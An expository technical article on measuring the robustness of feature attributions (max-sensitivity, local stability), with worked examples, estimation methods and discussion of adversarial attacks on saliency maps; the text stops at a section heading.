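# Max-sensitivity, local stability and average sensitivity: measuring and optimising the robustness of feature attributions

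## Feature attributions and the demand that they be robust

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The features might be the pixels of a medical scan or the fields of a loan application, and a doctor or lender can use the scores to see why the model labelled the scan malignant or the applicant a bad risk. An attribution method is robust if it gives similar attributions to nearby inputs. Since about 2018, researchers have measured robustness mainly with max-sensitivity (the largest change in the attribution close to an input), local stability (the largest change per unit of distance) and average sensitivity (the mean change).

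One example illustrates the worry behind these metrics. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) took an ImageNet photograph and a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, and searched for a slightly altered copy of the photograph whose attribution, or map of important pixels, differed as much as possible relative to the size of the alteration. A person can hardly tell the two images apart, and the network labelled both "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their attributions looked remarkably different. This worst-case search took too much computation to run on more than a few photographs of this size, so the example shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

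Robustness matters because people tend to apply an explanation of one input to others that look the same to them, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the properties researchers want explanations to have. A clinician who learns that one region of a scan drove a diagnosis may look for that region in the next patient, or use it to choose where to take a biopsy.

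### The model and the common attribution methods

The model is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^D\to\mathbb{R}$ that takes $D$ numbers and returns one. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of a single class, usually the predicted one. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, assume that one can query $f$ at any input $x$ for its output $f(x)$ and its gradient $\nabla f(x)$, the vector of rates at which the output changes as each feature changes alone. The explanation function $E$ assigns each input $x$ an attribution, which is a vector $E(x)\in\mathbb{R}^D$. The attribution and gradient at a fixed input $x_n$ are written $w_n$ and $g_n$.

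The simplest explanation function is the gradient itself, $E(x)=\nabla f(x)$. On images, people usually plot its absolute values and call the picture a saliency map. Its known weakness is saturation: a feature can matter a great deal to the output and still have a gradient near zero, because the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients get round this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $x^0$ (a black image, for instance) to $x$, and multiplying by the distance each feature has travelled:

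$$E(x)=(x-x^0)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x^0+t(x-x^0)\big)\,dt,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The scores then add up to $f(x)-f(x^0)$. SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over $S$ noisy copies of the input, $E(x)=\frac1S\sum_s\nabla f(\tilde x_s)$ with $\tilde x_s\sim\mathcal N(x,\delta^2 I)$, so that $\delta$ sets how far from $x$ the copies stray.

LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME samples points around $x$, fits a linear model to the values of $f$ there, and reports the coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature joins a set of others, averaged over the possible sets. The scores therefore depend on how a feature's absence is defined.

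These methods do not all estimate the same quantity, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Robustness instead concerns how much one method's attributions change between neighbouring inputs, which depends as much on the shape of the model as on the method. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to a two-dimensional toy dataset, both gave stable attributions for a linear classifier and erratic ones for a two-layer neural network.

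### How far attributions move

The best-known early evidence comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. They treated the attribution as a target for attack. Given an image $x$, they looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(E(x),E(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

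with the further condition that the predicted label stays the same. Here $D$ is some measure of dissimilarity between attributions, and the bound means that no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, a small pretrained network called SqueezeNet, and three attribution methods: the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network relative to a reference input.

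The baseline attack moved every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, without optimising. At $\epsilon=8$ (pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 255), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the three methods. The optimised attacks changed the attributions much more. One lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the scores in a region chosen beforehand. In one example, the attribution for a trailer truck moved onto the cloud above it. The predicted labels stayed the same throughout, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

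The 30% figure is less serious than it sounds, because the top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and a map can lose most of them while still highlighting the same object. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random noise altered local pockets of the maps but did not much alter their overall shape. The directed attacks are stronger evidence, though they show more about what an adversary could do than about what happens to an ordinary user with a slightly noisy camera.

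Their account of the cause starts from the change in the gradient under a small step $\delta$, which is approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $x$. A linear model has $H=0$, so its gradient attribution never moves. Now add a single non-linearity, $f(x)=h(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is here a vector of model weights. The relative change in each feature's score is $w^\top\delta\,h''/h'$. An attacker who sets $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes this $\epsilon\|w\|_1h''/h'$, and $\|w\|_1$ can grow like $\sqrt D$ even when the ordinary length of $w$ stays fixed. Many imperceptible changes, all in the harmful direction, add up. In line with this, the low-resolution images of CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than those of ImageNet.

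However, the toy model can't reproduce the reordering of features seen in the attacks on real networks. Its gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their ranking by size never changes. To change the ranking, the gradient has to change direction, which requires a more complicated network.

None of this makes the attributions wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues state that a saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and that the two maps differ because the network's slope differs. Whether the maps should still be similar depends on their use, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola doubt that there is an absolute answer. Someone debugging a model may want every quirk in its behaviour traced to the pixels that cause it. Someone studying the phenomenon the model has learned has more reason to want only the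 features the model uses consistently across a neighbourhood, and may reasonably demand attributions more stable than the model itself.

### From an intuition to a number

Measuring whether nearby inputs receive similar attributions requires several definitions, starting with what counts as nearby. The usual neighbourhood is the set of inputs within a radius $r$ of $x$ under some norm. For categorical data, a tiny continuous step is meaningless, so other real records from the test set make better neighbours. The neighbourhood can also be restricted to inputs with the same predicted label as $x$, as in the attacks on ImageNet.

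Another choice is how to measure the distance between two attributions. Common measures are Euclidean distance, rank correlation, the overlap of the top $k$ features and, for images, indices of visual similarity. These can lead to opposite conclusions. In the one-layer model above, the Euclidean distance between neighbouring gradients may be large while the ranking of the features by absolute score is identical. The random-noise result was a milder case, in which the change was large when measured by top-1,000 overlap but looked small.

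Finally, a neighbourhood contains many inputs, so a robustness measure must reduce many distances to one value. Max-sensitivity, local stability and average sensitivity differ mainly in how they do this.

### What robustness is not

LIME and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so running either of them twice on the same $x$ gives two different vectors. This variation affects robustness scores even though it has nothing to do with the input. If an evaluator compares $E(x)$ and $E(z)$ using fresh samples for each, some difference remains even when $z$ is practically equal to $x$, and a metric that divides by $\|x-z\|$ can make it arbitrarily large. Using the same random draws at both inputs removes most of the problem. Taking more samples also reduces it, with the error falling roughly as $1/\sqrt S$ for $S$ samples. Sensitivity to a method's own settings is a separate problem. Subhash and colleagues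 cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which image attributions depended heavily on such settings, which for SmoothGrad are the number of samples and the width of the noise.

Smoothness is the property most easily mistaken for robustness, partly because of the name SmoothGrad. Tadesse and colleagues define it as variation among the scores within one attribution, with a loss that adds up

$$\sum_{d,d'}|E_d(x)-E_{d'}(x)|^2\,\tilde S_{dd'}$$

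over inputs, where $\tilde S_{dd'}$ is large for related features such as neighbouring pixels. There is only one $x$ in this expression. A linear model whose weights alternate between $+5$ and $-5$ has a perfectly robust gradient attribution and a very unsmooth one. For $f(x)=\sin(k\sum_d x_d)$ it is the other way round: all features share the same score at every input, so the attribution is perfectly smooth, but for large $k$ that shared score swings between $k$ and $-k$ over a tiny distance. SmoothGrad averages over inputs and so acts on robustness. In the image examples of Tadesse and colleagues, widening its noise left the maps as grainy from pixel to pixel as before, whereas optimising for smoothness directly did clean them up.

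Robust predictions do not guarantee robust attributions. For example, the output of $f(x)=a\sin(x/a)$ with $a=0.001$ stays between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, yet its gradient goes from $1$ to $-1$ within a step of about $0.003$. Conversely, a steep linear function has a constant gradient even though its output changes quickly. In practice the two kinds of robustness are connected. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, extended the analysis from gradients to methods that score a feature by removing it, such as SHAP. They derived upper bounds on how much these attributions can change when the input or the model changes, and found that the attributions became more robust when they limited how steeply the model's output can change. A poor robustness score may therefore reflect the network as much as the attribution method, and *Rethinking Robustness*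 (2025) proposes a metric meant to distinguish the two.

### Faithfulness, in two forms

An explanation function that returns the same vector for every input is perfectly robust but carries no information about $f$. Robustness alone is not enough, so *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) lists stability and faithfulness as separate requirements. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does. Researchers have formalised it in many ways, two of which matter most here.

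Gradient matching takes the gradient as the truth about the model and measures the squared distance from it. Over a set of inputs the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{grad}}=\sum_n\|w_n-g_n\|_2^2 .$$

The plain gradient gets a perfect score of zero by this standard at every input, even if it varies greatly from one input to the next. The gradients behind both mastiff maps therefore score zero.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, asks whether the attribution can predict what happens when the input changes substantially. Choose a distribution of perturbations $I$, subtract a draw from the input, and record the actual drop in output, $f(x)-f(x-I)$. The attribution's own prediction of that drop is $I^\top E(x)$, the size of each feature's change times its score, summed. Infidelity is the mean squared error of the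 prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(E,f,x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Gradient-matching loss and infidelity can favour different attributions, as a small example shows. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and $x=(2,3)$. The gradient is $(3,2)$, which has zero gradient-matching loss. Let the only perturbation set both features to zero, so that $I=(2,3)$. The output drops by 6, but the gradient predicts a drop of $2\cdot3+3\cdot2=12$, so its infidelity is $(12-6)^2=36$. The vector $(1.5,1)$, the average gradient on the line from the origin to $x$, predicts a drop of exactly 6 and has zero infidelity, but its gradient-matching loss is $1.5^2+1^2=3.25$.

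Because infidelity is quadratic in the attribution, its minimiser is a least-squares solution, $\mathbb E[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$, when the inverse exists. Yeh and colleagues used this to show that several familiar methods are optimal for particular perturbations. If $I$ moves one feature at a time by an amount that shrinks to zero, the optimum is the gradient. If $I$ removes random subsets of features with suitable probabilities, the optimum multiplied by the input gives the Shapley values. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which perturbations were used.

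The same paper offers some evidence that low infidelity is useful to people. The experimenters trained two classifiers on images that had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at attributions and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, but only 47%, 50% and 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which is close to chance. The comparison favoured the infidelity-minimising attribution, because the perturbations behind its infidelity score covered exactly the left or the right half of the image, and participants had to guess which half mattered.

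## Max-sensitivity: the largest change within a radius

Yeh and colleagues defined max-sensitivity in 2019, in the paper that also introduced infidelity. For an input $x$ and a radius $r$ it is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(E,f,x,r)=\max_{\|z-x\|\le r}\|E(z)-E(x)\|,$$

the greatest distance between the attribution at $x$ and the attribution at any input within $r$ of it. Lower is better, and zero means that the attribution is the same throughout the neighbourhood. The score belongs to a single input, so evaluators usually average it over a sample of test inputs.

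We can compute max-sensitivity by hand for the earlier example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, whose gradient at $z$ is $(z_2,z_1)$. Moving the input changes the gradient by the same two amounts in swapped order, so the gradient moves exactly as far as the input does. If the neighbourhood is a disc of radius $r$, the max-sensitivity of the gradient is therefore $r$ at every input.

### Norm, radius and scale

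If the neighbourhood is instead the $L_\infty$ ball, each feature may change by up to $r$. In two dimensions this ball is a square with corners $r\sqrt2$ from its centre, and the score in the example rises to $r\sqrt2$ although neither the model nor the attribution method has changed. With $D$ features the corners are $r\sqrt D$ away. Yeh and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ ball with $r=0.1$ for every dataset in their experiments. In Euclidean distance, that ball extends to 2.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and to about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The same radius therefore describes very different neighbourhoods, and scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

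Increasing the radius can never lower the score, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The radius is measured in the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, roughly three times the $\epsilon=8$ at which Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated their attacks. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set the radius for each dataset based on the distance between images of different classes. They used 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA, a set of face photographs.

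The definition includes every neighbour, even those that the model labels differently from $x$. Huang and colleagues exclude these neighbours, as the ImageNet attacks did, which can lower the maximum but cannot raise it. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has an option to return no score when the prediction changes.

The scale of the attributions matters most when comparing methods. Multiplying a model's output by ten multiplies its gradient and the raw score by ten, but doesn't change the ranking of the features. Yeh and colleagues therefore scale every attribution to unit length before measuring distances. The score is then $\sqrt2$ for perpendicular attributions and reaches its maximum of 2 when they point in opposite directions. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, instead divides $\|E(z)-E(x)\|$ by the length of $E(x)$ alone, so the score has no upper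 limit. Quantus normalises the attributions only if the user asks for it.

These conventions can reverse a comparison. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, integrated gradients with the origin as reference give each feature the score $x_1x_2/2$. At $x=(2,3)$, with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the max-sensitivities are as follows.

| Attribution | Raw distance | Divided by the length of $E(x)$ | Both vectors scaled to unit length |
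|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.141 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.361 | 0.085 | 0 |

On the first two scales, integrated gradients are more than twice as sensitive as the gradient. On the third they have zero sensitivity, because their two scores are always equal and the vector never changes direction. Scaling to unit length hides any change in the overall size of an attribution. A heat map coloured relative to its brightest pixel would not show such a change either, but someone who reads the scores as shares of a change in output would notice it.

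The scale of published scores is not always clear. An appendix table in the paper by Yeh and colleagues reports a max-sensitivity of 2.32 for the gradient on MNIST, which is impossible for vectors of unit length, so they probably did not use the same scaling throughout.

### Finite even where the gradient jumps

A year earlier, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had proposed dividing the change in the attribution by the distance to the neighbour and taking the largest ratio. Yeh and colleagues preferred the plain difference because the ratio can be unbounded when the attribution is the gradient of a ReLU network, which is a very common case. A ReLU unit computes $\max(0,v)$, so the network's output is made of linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders.

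A simple example is $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, whose gradient is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At $x=-0.001$, a neighbour just across zero is barely more than 0.001 away and its gradient differs by 1, so the ratio is about 1,000. At $x=-0.0001$ the ratio is about 10,000, and it keeps growing as $x$ approaches zero, while the max-sensitivity with $r=0.1$ stays at 1. More generally, if no attribution is longer than $M$, no two can be more than $2M$ apart, so max-sensitivity is at most $2M$. Such an $M$ always exists for the gradients of a ReLU network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many gradients.

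Max-sensitivity can be finite and still change abruptly between nearby inputs. In the same example it is 0 at $x=-0.11$, where the neighbourhood stops just short of the jump, and 1 at $x=-0.09$. A jump right beside the input also raises the score no more than an equal jump at the edge of the ball, although the nearer one is far more likely to affect a user whose data are slightly noisy. Captum's documentation repeats the argument that max-sensitivity is easier to estimate than the ratio. A tiny denominator cannot inflate max-sensitivity, but finding the maximum is a separate difficulty.

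### Estimating the maximum by sampling

Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by drawing 50 random points from the ball, computing the attribution at each, and keeping the largest distance from $E(x)$. They report the average over 50 images. Every point needs a fresh attribution, which is one reason to keep the number of points small. Their version of SmoothGrad averages 200 noisy copies of the input, so scoring it on a single image takes $51\times200=10{,}200$ gradients. By default, the software library Captum draws 10 points with a radius of 0.02, while Quantus draws 200 with a noise bound of 0.2.

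The maximum over a sample can't exceed the maximum over the whole ball, so a sampled score is only a lower bound on max-sensitivity. The size of the gap depends on how much of the neighbourhood contains the large changes. If they fill a share $p$ of it, $n$ independent uniform samples all miss them with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

At $x=-0.09$ in the ReLU example, the neighbourhood runs from $-0.19$ to $0.01$, and the gradient differs from its value at $x$ only in the last 0.01, or 5% of the interval. If every sample misses that strip, the estimate is 0 instead of 1. This happens with probability $0.95^{50}\approx0.08$ for 50 samples and $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ for 10. Averaged over many such inputs, the reported score would be about 0.92 with 50 samples and 0.40 with 10, when the correct value is 1. Two evaluators using the same model, method and radius could therefore publish very different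 scores because their sample sizes differ.

A 95% chance of hitting a region with share $p$ takes roughly $3/p$ samples. A share of 5% takes 59 samples, and a share of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Undersampling can also rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose that method A's attribution changes by 1 in 1% of the neighbourhood and nowhere else, while method B's changes by 0.5 in 20% of it. A has the higher max-sensitivity. But a set of 50 random samples includes A's change only 39% of the time and B's almost always, so the average scores are 0.39 for A and 0.5 for B. The sampled score depends on how common a change is as well as on its size, although max-sensitivity is defined by size alone.

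Sampling also fails for smooth attributions, because in many dimensions a random step almost never points in the worst direction. If the one-layer model $f(x)=h(w^\top x)$ from the discussion of the attacks has $D$ equal weights and $\|w\|_2=1$, and $h''$ is roughly constant in the neighbourhood, a step $\delta$ changes the gradient by a vector of length $|h''|\,|w^\top\delta|$. For the attacker's step, which follows the signs of the weights, $|w^\top\delta|=r\sqrt D$, or $28r$ for an MNIST digit. In a uniformly random step, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. The standard deviation of $w^\top\delta$ is then only $r/\sqrt3\approx0.58r$, and the largest $|w^\top\delta|$ in 50 draws is typically about $1.4r$. Fifty samples would thus recover about 5% of the true max-sensitivity, and half a million would recover about 10%.

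### Searching for the worst neighbour

The alternative is to search for the maximum, which the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues do by gradient ascent. Each of 300 steps moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the dissimilarity between the new attribution and the original, then clips the image back into the $L_\infty$ ball. The search returns the most dissimilar attribution from any step where the image keeps its label.

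ReLU networks cause problems for this method too. The search needs the derivative of the attribution. For gradient attributions, this is a second derivative of the model, which is zero within each linear piece, so the search has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, the smooth function $\log(1+e^v)$, when computing the steps. The images they found also changed the attributions of the original ReLU network.

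Huang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs and the finished attributions, not derivatives. It can therefore be used with LIME and SHAP, for which a derivative may not exist. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random points in the ball. Each point's fitness is the mean squared difference between its attribution and that of the original image, with a minus sign if the label has changed. For a fixed number of features, mean squared difference ranks neighbours in the same order as Euclidean distance, so the search in effect maximises the quantity in the definition. Fitter points are more likely to become parents. Pairs of parents exchange a random half of their pixels, some pixels of the offspring change at random, and the process repeats for 500 rounds.

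For comparison, Huang and colleagues gave plain random sampling the same budget of 500,000 points per image, ten thousand times the 50 that Yeh and colleagues used. These are the average max-sensitivities over 100 test images:

| Dataset | Random sampling | Genetic search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

The attributions were clearly not of unit length, so values can't be compared across rows, but the ratios within each row can. On CelebA, the largest change found with half a million random points was only 6% of the largest found by the search. Random sampling may fall even further short of the true maximum, because the search can also miss the worst neighbour, which makes both results lower bounds.

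The same experimenters estimated the share of neighbours that keep their label but whose attribution has a correlation below 0.4 with the original. Because plain counting would need far too many samples, they split the event into a chain of less demanding ones, each with a probability of about 0.1 given the one before, and multiplied the estimates. Averaging the logarithms over ten images gave shares of about 5 in a million for MNIST, 45% for CIFAR-10 and 2 in $10^{14}$ for CelebA. In another experiment, with 100 images per dataset, the corresponding figures were 2%, 8 in a billion and 4 in ten billion. The datasets rank differently in the two experiments, which suggests that the share varies by many orders of magnitude from image to image, so no fixed number of samples will suit all of them. At 5 in a million, a sample of 50 random points will almost certainly contain no such neighbours,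 and a sample of 500,000 will contain about two or three.

An evaluator who cares only about accidental noise might still reasonably prefer the sampled score, since neighbours this rare will hardly ever occur in use. But the largest of 50 random changes estimates roughly the 98th or 99th percentile of the change under uniform noise, rather than the maximum. A report should describe it that way and give the number of samples.

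### An upper bound for gradient attributions

Sampling and searching both approach the maximum from below. For the gradient attribution, $E(x)=\nabla f(x)$, the curvature of the model gives a bound from above, which Yeh and colleagues derive in an appendix. Suppose that $f$ is twice differentiable and that the norm of its Hessian, meaning the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, is at most $L$ everywhere in the Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around $x$. For any step $\delta$ within the ball, adding up the change in the gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

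$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1\nabla^2f(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt .$$

The whole line lies inside the ball, so the integrand is never longer than $L\|\delta\|$, and

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|\le L\|\delta\|\le Lr .$$

Max-sensitivity is therefore at most $Lr$. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the Hessian swaps the two components of a vector without changing its length, so $L=1$ and the bound is $r$, which equals the value found by hand.

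The bound has to match the norm and scale of the score. In an $L_\infty$ ball, a step can have Euclidean length up to $r\sqrt D$, so the bound becomes $Lr\sqrt D$, with $L now covering that larger region. If the evaluator divides by the length of the original attribution, as Captum does, the bound must also be divided by $\|\nabla f(x)\|$. The bound is then weakest where the gradient is close to zero, as for a saturated output, and even slight curvature there can produce a large relative change.

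The argument fails for ReLU networks because the Hessian does not exist at the borders between the linear pieces. It is zero everywhere else, so ignoring the borders would wrongly give $\max(0,x)$ a max-sensitivity of zero. Smoothing the ReLU makes the bound valid again, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. The function $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta v})$ approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and its second derivative reaches $\beta/4$. With $\beta=1000$ and $r=0.1$, the bound at zero is 25, although the function's gradient always lies between 0 and 1.

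To apply the bound one also needs a value for $L$. Yeh and colleagues offer a formula for softplus networks without bias terms that uses only the weight matrices $W_i$ of the layers, namely $L=\prod_i\|W_i\|^2/4$. The formula is wrong, as a network with two layers of one unit each and both weights equal to 1 shows. Here $f(x)=\sigma(\sigma(x))$ with $\sigma(v)=\log(1+e^v)$, and the formula gives $\frac14\cdot\frac14=0.0625$. The chain rule gives

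$$f''(x)=\sigma''(\sigma(x))\,\sigma'(x)^2+\sigma'(\sigma(x))\,\sigma''(x),$$

which at $x=0$ is $\frac29\cdot\frac14+\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac29\approx0.22$, more than three times the supposed maximum. The error lies in multiplying the curvatures of the layers together. In the chain rule each layer's curvature multiplies the slopes of the other layers, and the resulting terms add up. Since $\sigma'$ is below 1 and $\sigma''$ is at most $\frac14$, a correct bound for this network is $\frac14+\frac14=\frac12$.

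The mistake does not affect the general bound $Lr$, which holds for any valid $L$. Estimating $L$ from the Hessian at random points may give a bound that is too low, because the sample may miss the places where the curvature is greatest. Huang and colleagues cite a stricter approach for gradient-based attributions. It passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network's forward and backward computations as intervals, which certifies how far the attribution can move.

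## Local stability: the change in attribution per unit of distance

Max-sensitivity gives a jump at the edge of the neighbourhood the same weight as a jump right beside the input. Local stability instead divides each change in the attribution by the distance to the neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined it in 2018 as

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x),\,z\neq x}\frac{\|E(x)-E(z)\|_2}{\|x-z\|_2},$$

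where $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. Lower is better. Its other name, the local Lipschitz estimate, comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input.

For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the gradient moves as far as the input does, so the ratio is 1 at every input and radius, whereas the max-sensitivity grows with the radius. In general, moving to a neighbour within distance $r$ changes the attribution by at most $r$ times the largest ratio, $\hat L(x)$. Yeh and colleagues point out that max-sensitivity therefore never exceeds $r\hat L(x)$.

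A second version replaces the ball with real data. Given a set $X$ of records, such as the test set, it takes the largest ratio over the records near $x$:

$$\tilde L_X(x)=\max_{z\in X,\;0<\|x-z\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(x)-E(z)\|_2}{\|x-z\|_2}.$$

This suits categorical features and data that vary so little in some directions that most inputs in the ball could never occur. It takes little compute because it needs only one attribution per record. However, it is a weaker test because it misses any neighbour outside the sample where the attribution changes sharply, and a record with no neighbour within $\epsilon$ gets no score.

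### Why the condition is local

A global Lipschitz constant would be the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rejected it because very different inputs need not have similar attributions. This argument is weaker than it looks, since the ratio divides by the distance between the inputs. If the attribution never changes faster than $K$ per unit of distance on the line between two inputs, their ratio cannot exceed $K$, however far apart they are. The steepest place in the input space therefore determines the global constant. A better reason for a local condition is that this place may be far from any real data, and a lender learns nothing about the explanation of a particular application from one number for the whole space.

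The local definition also compares each neighbour only with $x$, not with other neighbours. If the attribution jumps by 1 at a distance of 0.05 from $x$, the ratio at $x$ is about 20, but the ratio between two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily large.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the ratio as unitless and without an ideal value, so they use it only to compare methods. But the result of such a comparison can depend on the units of the input. At $x=(2,3)$ and for a very small radius, the ratio for $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ is 1 for the gradient and 2.55 for integrated gradients with the origin as reference. If both features are recorded in units ten times as large, the input becomes $(0.2,0.3)$ and the model computes $100x_1x_2$. The gradient becomes ten times larger and distances ten times smaller, so the gradient's ratio rises to 100. Integrated gradients do not change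 with the units, so their ratio rises only tenfold, to 25.5. The gradient is therefore more stable than integrated gradients in the original units but less stable in the larger ones.

### Searching without derivatives

Most attribution software does not supply the derivatives that gradient ascent needs, and LIME and SHAP are slow to run at each new point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a technique for maximising a function that is slow to evaluate and whose derivatives are unavailable. It fits a statistical model to the ratios computed so far and uses it to predict the ratio at every untried neighbour, with a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm then computes the true ratio at a neighbour where the prediction is high or very uncertain, updates the model and repeats. The researchers allowed 200 evaluations per input, but 40 for LIME and SHAP, with $\epsilon=0.1$.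 They used an $L_\infty$ box because it is easier to search than a Euclidean ball.

Like the searches for max-sensitivity, this search gives only a lower bound. Bayesian optimisation usually works best with a few dozen variables at most, so 200 evaluations are unlikely to find the worst neighbour of a 784-pixel digit. The smaller budget for LIME and SHAP makes their scores too low relative to those of the other methods.

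Random variation between runs has the opposite effect, because dividing by a small distance magnifies it and a search for large ratios will favour very close neighbours. The amount of variation depends on the method and the data. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. For a random forest on two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores every time. On the other two, its scores for the less important features overlapped between runs. LIME's feature rankings were generally less reliable than SHAP's.

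### The experiments of 2018

For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on several standard datasets from the UCI repository and scored LIME and SHAP. They sampled 200 test points from each dataset according to the main text, but 100 according to a figure caption. They reported the results only as plots. In one example from the Boston housing data, two almost identical inputs had considerably different attributions. They also trained a logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. Its features are categorical, so they used the data-point version on about 600 test records and displayed the pair with the largest ratio.

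They scored seven methods on 100 MNIST digits: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, the gradient times the input, integrated gradients, layerwise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the network) and occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records the change in output). Gaussian noise alone, without a worst-case search, dramatically changed some attributions, especially those of LIME and occlusion, but barely changed the predicted probability. The worst-case search affected all seven methods, LIME most of all. LIME scored patches of pixels and highlighted only a few, so a small change in the input could alter a large area of the attribution map.

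Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods which query the model at perturbed inputs are less stable than gradient-based ones. The evidence for this ranking is limited. Their ratio does not adjust for the size of the attributions, and LIME coefficients, gradients and SHAP scores are on different scales. The random forests' outputs are piecewise constant and jump whenever a feature crosses a threshold, so SHAP scores can jump there too. When they do, the ratio for an input right beside the threshold has no upper limit, and the published score depends on how close to the threshold the search got.

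### Unbounded ratios at ReLU boundaries

The gradient of a ReLU network has the same problem, as the earlier example of $\max(0,x)$ showed. To see how the ratio depends on the weights, suppose that one unit contributes $a\max(0,w^\top x+b)$ to the output and that the rest of the network is linear near $x$. At the boundary $w^\top x+b=0$, the gradient jumps by $aw$, which has length $|a|\|w\|$. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|$. A neighbour just across the boundary therefore gives a ratio close to

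$$\frac{|a|\,\|w\|^2}{|w^\top x+b|}.$$

This ratio grows without limit as $x$ approaches the boundary, although the jump itself is finite.

This also makes the average over a test set unreliable. For $\max(0,x)$ with inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the 90% of inputs more than 0.1 from the boundary score 0, and the others score $1/|x|$. The expected score is infinite because $\int_0^{0.1}dx/x$ diverges. The average is typically about 4 over 100 test inputs and about 9 over 10,000, and it keeps rising as the test set grows, while the median stays at 0. For gradients of ReLU networks, an evaluator should therefore report the median or another percentile instead of the mean.

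Switching to another attribution method removes the jump in some cases but not others. For $\max(0,x)$ with zero as reference, the integrated-gradients score equals $\max(0,x)$, so its ratio never exceeds 1. For $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ with the origin as reference, the integration path to $(1,1)$ runs entirely along the boundary. Inputs near $(1,1)$ have attributions close to $(1,-1)$ on one side of the boundary and exactly $(0,0)$ on the other, so the ratio is again unbounded.

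### Astuteness: a probability instead of a maximum

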